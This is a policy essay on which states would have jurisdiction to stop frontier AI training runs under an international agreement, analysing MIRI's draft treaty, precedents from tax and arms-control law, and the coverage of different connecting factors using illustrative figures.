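A member can prohibit a training run by passing a law, even if it has no inspectors. A duty to prevent the run requires more, though international courts don't usually require the state to succeed. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing about the massacre at Srebrenica, in Bosnia. The Genocide Convention sets no territorial limit on that duty, and the Court measured the duty's extent partly by a state's capacity to influence the people responsible.

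A training treaty could use the same test. P would then have to act whenever its company could cut off the developer, whoever owned the subsidiary. But many states have some influence over a large cluster, and each could claim that another had more.

Members also have to put these duties into their own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but in July 2012, 116 members (62%) had legislation that applied abroad, according to the OPCW, which oversees the convention. OPCW (2021) reports that in July 2020, 119 members (62%) had legislation that fully covered the convention's initial measures. A training agreement would probably have fewer members, but a member that is slow to legislate could be the one hosting the training run.

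### The MIRI draft, article by article

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025, with fifteen articles and commentary. Scher and colleagues describe the text as illustrative and leave many details to annexes, so some gaps are to be expected.

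In Article I, each party promises to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". The phrase suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond borders but doesn't specify how far. Article II defines twenty terms, but not "jurisdiction".

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit the example run would pass in about 11 hours. Each party must stop entities within its jurisdiction from conducting such runs, but Article IV does not ban assistance, so it probably does not cover P's cloud company. Another paragraph requires a party that discovers a run above the limit to report and halt it, and does not limit this duty to runs in the party's jurisdiction. Read literally, this paragraph would require P to halt such a run in H as soon as P learned of it, which is probably not what the drafters intended.

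Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at "the training facility". This rule applies by location, as does the register of chips in Article V. If a cluster within a party's jurisdiction is more powerful than 16 H100s, the party must place it in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party must send the coalition's technical body a list of the chips, with their location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the list at least every 90 days. The cluster in the example is 4,000 times the threshold, so H would have to list it, but would not have to name the customer.

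Scher and colleagues also consider Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but couldn't easily join as a state because its status is disputed. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

### What members owe one another about non-members

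Members would have to assist, or at least not impede, one another's reasonable measures against development in non-member states. They would be encouraged, but not required, to help detect it. Under Article VI, they would normally refuse to send AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-member states or to any entity outside a member state. If H hadn't joined, they would therefore also refuse to supply a subsidiary in H of P's company, whatever the parent's nationality.

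A member that leaves must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. This is meant to prevent a state from joining, buying chips and then leaving with them.

Article XII allows members to go much further. If there is credible evidence that any state or company is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, a member may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. Force is a last resort, and except in emergencies members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Because the connecting factor is the threat, and the draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, the example run could be subject to such actions even if H, P and N had all stayed out of the agreement.

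The legal basis for this article is weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many states reject a right to strike before an attack is imminent. Members can promise not to treat such a strike by another member as aggression, but they can't make that promise for H.

### Rentals, split runs and weights

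The commentary on Article VI accepts that developers from non-member states could rent chips in member states, because inspectors would be watching those chips, but adds that members could ban such rentals if necessary. Article I seems stricter. It lets only parties "own or operate" chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and a developer that sends commands to 64,000 rented chips is arguably operating them. The treaty is even less clear about a member's cloud company that already has chips in a non-member state. Article VI would stop new shipments, but no article expressly requires the company to stop renting out the chips already there.

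The draft partly covers training runs split across countries. It defines a training run as a computational process without mentioning location, which supports adding up the work done at every site. It also counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Three groups of 10 H100s networked this way, each in a different country, would therefore form one cluster above the 16-chip threshold, but the draft does not specify which country must declare it.

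Another weak point is training split into several runs over time. The limit on further training of a finished model is 10^23 FLOP per run, with no stated limit on the total. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, then more than double its total training compute through a dozen further runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Inspectors would have to approve each further run in a member state, but no approval would be needed in N.

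Article VIII, which restricts research, does address work divided among countries. It bars parties from assisting prohibited research, including by funding it, hosting it or providing controlled chips. The commentary gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. This closely resembles the running example, but Article VIII covers research into better training methods, not a large run that uses existing ones. Adding the same list of prohibited forms of assistance to Article IV would remove most of the doubt about P's company.

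No article of the agreement controls the export of weights. The omission makes some sense because the agreement aims to stop dangerous models from being trained at all, but weights can still arrive from outside it. Barnett explains that a model needing 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and that verifying the deletion of every copy is prohibitively difficult. If N's developer sent the example model to a company in a member state, that company couldn't train it much further. Whether the company could run the model would depend on whether it counted as superintelligence, which Article I forbids members to deploy.

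MIRI doesn't appear to have revised the articles since November 2025. Its *Summary* (May 2026) still summarizes the November text. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

### Other texts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, takes principles from both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which use different connecting factors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies inspections to nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, but has no clause on what private citizens do abroad. Drafters who follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty would leave the engineers in the example to the state where they work. If they follow the Chemical Weapons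 Convention, they can reach citizens abroad, but they also keep its gap for companies.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the convention creates no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose models. The convention's scope depends mainly on who is acting. Members must apply it to public authorities and to companies working for those authorities, but have more choice about how to deal with other companies. It also largely excludes research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, so most training runs would fall outside it.

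### Deciding who acts first

Even a well-drafted clause can make several members responsible for the same run, so a treaty may need a rule for which of them acts first. NATO's 1951 agreement on troops stationed abroad has such a rule for crimes that both countries could prosecute. The soldier's own state has the first right to prosecute if the offence arose from official duty, and the host state has it in most other cases. If the state with that right decides not to prosecute, it must notify the other as soon as practicable.

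The global minimum tax, which countries negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a longer queue. It aims to make large multinational groups pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. Suppose a group with its ultimate parent in P earns €100 million in H, which taxes it at 9%. Leaving aside a deduction for local staff and assets, the group owes a further €6 million:

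1. H can collect the €6 million itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If H doesn't, P can collect it from the parent company.
3. If P doesn't either, other participating countries where the group operates can collect it, dividing it according to the group's staff and assets in each.

H gains little by keeping its tax low, because the group pays the €6 million anyway and another government gets it. For this reason, low-tax countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Singapore introduced domestic top-up taxes in 2025.

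A training agreement could copy the queue. Suppose members learn on day 30 that the example run will exceed 10^26 FLOP. H would have 48 hours to stop it. If H hadn't joined or did nothing, P would have the next 48 hours to make its company cut off the developer. After that, the duty would pass to any other member with authority over the developer or the supply of chips. P's turn would end on day 34, still 11 days before the run passed the limit. If H expected P to stop the run anyway, H would have less reason to tolerate it.

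The comparison with tax fails partly because a tax authority can collect money a year late, with interest, but a state can't undo a finished training run. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the run would become illegal before H's first 48 hours were over, so the queue would have to start when the developer signed the contract. MIRI's procedure for disputes between members is also too slow, because it allows five days for an explanation.

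The states in the queue also have different powers. P can collect the same €6 million that H could have, but it can't stop a run in H as surely as H can. A government gains money by collecting a tax but loses business by stopping a training run, so members might prefer to wait for someone else to act.

Taxing a profit twice is unfair, but stopping a training run twice does no extra harm. A training agreement could therefore let any member with a valid claim act immediately, and use an order of priority only to decide which member must act.

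The minimum tax also shows that a powerful state can get its companies exempted from part of the sequence. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the second and third steps, leaving only the domestic top-up taxes. A similar exemption in a training agreement would remove the back-up for American cloud companies operating in non-member states.

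## Which rule is hardest to evade

Drafters can use more than one connecting factor. A clause could oblige members to act whenever any one of the cluster, the cloud company, the customer or the chips comes from a member state, or only when several of these links are present. Such clauses are difficult to compare because people use "hard to evade" to mean at least three things.

"Hardest to evade" may mean that a rule applies to the largest share of frontier runs, that a developer has to change and spend the most to get outside it, or that members can best detect a breach and stop it in time. A rule can do well by one measure and badly by another. For example, a ban on members' own developers is expensive to escape because the company has to move its managers and researchers, but it doesn't cover any developer from N.

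### Getting out and getting caught

A developer can easily evade the territorial rule if a country outside the agreement has chips for rent. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), found that 30 countries had public cloud regions with GPUs. The US and China had 49 of these regions, and the other 28 countries had 52. If only the US and China joined an agreement, a developer could look for a host in those 28 countries, though probably few of them could supply 64,000 chips at once.

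The developer can escape the provider rule only by renting from a cloud company from a non-member state or by buying its own cluster. By the earlier estimate, the cluster would cost $1.9 billion, compared with $390 million in rent. The chip-origin rule is even harder to evade. The example run would need 80,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which run at four-fifths of an H100's speed, and that is more than an eighth of the 600,000 that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

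Satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that with active concealment nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The cluster in the example falls within that range. Sales records narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 15 clusters of 64,000 chips, but it is a rough upper bound, not an estimate of how many are hidden.

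A lower cap on training computation makes detection much harder. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap total computation, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, while a 10^24 FLOP run takes only 320. About a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

### Six cases

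The table shows whether each connecting factor gives at least one member a way to act in six kinds of run above the limit. "Abroad" means in a non-member state. All the chips come from a member's designer except in the last case.

| Case | Location | Provider | Customer | Chips | Weights | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Member's developer rents abroad from a member's provider | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | If sold in a member state |
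| 2. Member's developer rents abroad from a non-member's provider | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | If sold in a member state |
| 3. Non-member's developer rents in a member state from a member's provider | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | If sold in a member state |
| 4. Non-member's developer rents in a non-member state from a non-member's provider | No | No | No | Yes, mainly before delivery | No | If sold in a member state |
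| 5. Run split across members and non-members | At members' sites | Where members' companies operate | If the developer is a member's | Yes | Once the total passes the limit | If sold in a member state |
| 6. Run wholly outside, on domestic chips, for internal use | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The weights rule fails in the first two cases because the developer copies the model from a non-member state into a member state. Members have promised only to stop large models from being copied to non-member states. They could also ban imports of these models, but the developer could then leave the model abroad and query it remotely.

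In case 3, members can have the developer turned away, but their authority comes from the building or the cloud company, not from the customer's nationality. The "yes" under chips assumes that the treaty restricts the use of chips everywhere, unlike the US rule of November 2026, which National Law Review interprets as excluding data centers in the United States.

Case 4 is the version of the running example in which H, P and N have all stayed out, so the chips are the only link to members before any sale.

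For the split run in case 5, "at members' sites" becomes "no" if the treaty counts each site's computation separately. Under the weights rule, each exchange between sites is arguably an export, because it gives the non-member site what it needs to update its own copy of the model. But if the rule covers only models above 10^26 FLOP, it doesn't apply until day 45, when the non-member site already has a copy trained up to that limit.

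None of the six factors reaches case 6. Members could still pressure the state itself through trade restrictions or, under MIRI's draft, by force, but they would be responding to the danger, not to any link with the run.

Chip origin covers five of the six cases, more than any other factor except the market, which applies only if the developer wants to sell there. But after the chips are delivered, members can do less with this link than with any other. The territorial rule covers fewer cases, but the host can enforce it by cutting the power.

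### How much a combined rule covers

An invented example shows what happens when drafters combine the factors. Suppose that 40% of frontier runs take place outside member states, 30% use providers from non-member states, 80% have customers from non-member states and 10% use chips that no member designed. (The weights and the market are left out because they mostly matter after a run has finished.)

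On its own, the territorial rule covers 60% of runs, the provider rule 70%, the customer rule 20% and chip origin 90%. If any one link is enough, a run escapes only by being outside on all four counts. If the factors are independent, so that knowing where a run takes place gives no clue to who rents the cluster or who made the chips, the share that escapes is

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0096,

or about 1%, and the rule covers 99%. Even if the factors aren't independent, coverage can't fall below 90%, because every run that escapes must use non-member chips and only 10% of runs do.

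If the treaty requires all four links, coverage under independence is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0756,

or about 8%. It can never exceed 20%, the share of runs with a customer from a member state.

The US rule on remote access is a real example of a cumulative test. According to WilmerHale, it applies only when chips under US control provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered in a listed country or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. A developer can escape the rule by avoiding any one of these conditions. It could rent rival chips that the US doesn't control, move both its own headquarters and its ultimate parent's out of the listed countries, or stay under the threshold of 758 H100s. Staying under the threshold is impractical for a frontier run, because the developer would have to spread its 64,000 chips over about 85 sites, and the rule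 adds linked sites together.

### Why the links go together

The 99% figure is too optimistic because the factors are not independent. One country often supplies several of the links. If China stayed outside an agreement, a Chinese developer could train on Huawei chips in a Chinese cloud company's cluster in China, and all four links would be outside the agreement. A run on non-member chips is therefore much more likely than the average run to also have a non-member host, provider and customer.

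Suppose that 80% of the runs on non-member chips are also outside on the other three counts. Then 8% of all runs escape, and coverage falls from 99% to 92%, only two percentage points better than chip origin alone. With ten frontier runs a year, one run would escape nearly every year instead of one every ten years.

Policy also makes the links likely to occur together. The US rule exempts American companies in Singapore from a licence that local operators need, and The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the result as a two-tier market. If that market lasts, American cloud companies will probably own more of the American chips in Singapore, so a run there that has one link to the US will usually have a second.

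Developers also respond to rules, so shares measured before an agreement won't hold afterwards. When China's companies couldn't buy advanced chips, they rented them in nearby countries. According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access abroad would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year, with three-quarters of that coming from South-east Asia. The institute forecast 31% by the end of 2027, but made that forecast before the US restricted such rentals.

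Chinese firms could next move their training runs to clusters inside the United States. Six months before the November rule, Tan (2026) warned in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage these firms to rent American ones. Tan also thinks they have probably preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. This shift would help an agreement on training because it would move a run from case 4 to case 3, where members have several ways to stop it.

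### Should one link be enough?

The best argument for an "any link" rule is that it makes exit more expensive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has all four links to members. Moving the run to another host would cost it $40 million, hiring a non-member's provider $80 million, moving the company $100 million and switching to rival chips $600 million. The developer could escape a rule that requires all four links by breaking the cheapest one for $40 million, but to escape a rule that requires only one, it would have to break all four for $820 million, more than twice the rent for the run.

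Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several providers or countries. Under the provider rule, members might then have no further way to act, but if any link is enough, they can still act through the hosts, the developer or the chips.

But the $820 million is the price for a developer that starts with every link. A state laboratory with its own data center and domestic chips pays nothing, because the "any link" rule never covered it. The rule is therefore hardest to evade for the companies that members could already control fairly well.

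It also produces many more claims. In the example, 60% of runs have a link to a member by location, 70% by provider, 20% by customer and 90% by chips, so the average run has 2.4 links to members. Some of these links will lead to the same state and create no conflict, but others will lead to states with different laws or interests. A host that isn't a member may also have ordered the provider to do the opposite of what a member requires.

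Wide claims can also provoke retaliation. In 2025 the US extended its export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by listed Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earths. Tan notes that American tariffs were part of the reason for China's response. Both sides later suspended their measures for a year. A government that fears such a response may not use the powers it has. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed export restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the US hesitated even though it had a strong claim and a known target.

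Some of the links would be very slight. If a company in H trains a model in its own building, for its own use, on second-hand H100s, its only connection to a member is that an American company designed the chips. If one link is enough, the US has a claim over that run. The purpose of the agreement arguably justifies this, since the model is as dangerous as any other of its size. But chip design alone is hard to defend as a "genuine connection", and a rule that counted smaller contributions, such as one member's memory chips or another's factory equipment, would be even harder to defend.

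The long-term objection to an "any link" rule is that it gives states a reason to build supply chains with no links. According to Tan, some analysts think the cost of checking customers may push foreign data centers towards Chinese chips, although Chinese suppliers currently have very few to export. If the rule led rival chips to supply 30% of frontier runs instead of 10%, the guaranteed coverage in the example would fall from 90% to 70%.

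That is a serious drawback, but it would take years to appear and depends heavily on how many buyers the rule affects. A cap at 10^26 FLOP affects a handful of developers, while a cap at 10^24, or one combined with checks on every cloud customer, would give far more companies a reason to buy elsewhere.

### Broad coverage with an order of enforcement

One compromise is to require any two links. If the links are independent, this would cover 86% of runs in the example, and it would exclude the company in H with the second-hand chips. But about two-thirds of the runs that lose coverage are linked only by the origin of their chips. These include case 4, which a developer trying to avoid the agreement would choose.

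A better compromise keeps the "any link" test and settles which member must act first, as the tax and military agreements discussed earlier do. Suppose the order is the host state, then the provider's state, then the customer's, then the chip designer's. With the same invented shares, and assuming independence, the first duty would fall as follows:

| State that must act first | Calculation | Share of runs |
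|---|---|---|
| Host | 0.6 | 60% |
| Provider's state | 0.4 × 0.7 | 28% |
| Customer's state | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 2.4% |
| Chip designer's state | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 8.6% |
| None | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 1% |

Coverage is still 99%, but the claim with the weakest legal basis now comes first in fewer than 9% of runs, even though 90% of runs use members' chips. A host state that already intends to act has no reason to object to a second state's backup claim.

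The order suits the six cases fairly well. The provider's state leads in case 1, the customer's in case 2, the host in case 3 and the chip designer's in case 4, while nobody leads in case 6. In case 5, every member that hosts a site has to act, because stopping one site may not stop the rest.

This order is needed only for stopping a run. Every member can at any time prohibit its own developers from exceeding the limit, whatever its place in the order. The customer's state can therefore forbid a run before the developer has rented anything, even though it ranks low.

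Members would also have to share information quickly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cloud provider or host government might reasonably be expected to detect a violation before an international inspector would, and to report it. They also raise the problem of deciding whether the provider or the customer is to blame. As with a provider's legal challenge to an order, it would be sensible to pause the cluster first and settle the question afterwards.

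Tan's advice on cloud controls would reduce the burden further. Tan recommends applying the strictest customer checks to blacklisted companies and their affiliates, starting audits once a renter passes a compute threshold, and scrutinising licences closely only for clusters large enough for frontier training. Under a training agreement, a university renting 200 chips would then never enter the queue for review.

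The order binds only members, so in cases 1 and 2 the host can still tell the provider to carry on. It also gives members a duty to act without ensuring that they can. If the chip designer's state could stop only a quarter of the runs that fell to it, and every other member always succeeded, the agreement would stop about 93% of runs, not 99%.

### Who the members are

All these figures are for the case where the chip-designing states have joined. The next table changes that condition and keeps the customers' share at 0.8. Its figures are also invented.

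| States outside | Shares outside (location, provider, customer, chips) | Any link, if independent | Any link, at worst | Best single factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.4, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1 | 99% | 90% | Chips, 90% |
| Main host states too | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1 | 98% | 90% | Chips, 90% |
| Chip-designing states too | 0.4, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 91% | 70% | Provider, 70% |
| Both | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 81% | 70% | Provider, 70% |
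| Both, and their cloud companies | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 42% | 20% | Customer, 20% |

Losing the main host states barely changes coverage but makes runs much harder to stop, because the remaining members have to rely on remote access and the supply of new chips. If the host helps the operator resist, the run continues. Losing the chip-designing states lowers coverage more and removes the only link in case 4.

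In practice these losses would come together. The United States is the largest host, the home of the largest cloud companies and the leading designer of AI chips, so an agreement without it would look like the last row, and no choice of connecting factor would make up for its absence.

If the US joined and China didn't, the "any link" rule would work well against developers that depend on American chips and poorly against Chinese developers in China. China could also rent its own chips to others, and a developer in N could use them to escape all four links. If both joined, the members would control nearly all designs for advanced AI chips, and most computing power would be on their territory. The earlier estimate left about 10% of computing power outside the two countries, enough for 31 clusters like the one in the example. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates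 of 70% for the US and 15% for China, which would leave 15%, or about 47 clusters.

Barnett thinks a regime could start with the US and China and bring in their allies, and that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few states that don't comply. This would become harder if more countries developed frontier AI, or if fewer of them were closely aligned with either power.

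The main host states matter most after the US and China have joined the agreement. Chips already in Malaysia or the Gulf don't need another export licence to keep running, and a host outside the agreement can rent them to anyone. For this reason, Baker and colleagues want compliance commitments from every state with large-scale AI compute, and suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep the hardware in cooperative states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes access to advanced chips as an incentive to take part, which should appeal to a host that wants to replace its hardware every few years.

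The incentive is weaker for a state that has already bought what it needs. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. A state with 64,000 H100s in storage and its own developer could carry out the example run without further help from any member, even though members had supplied all the chips.
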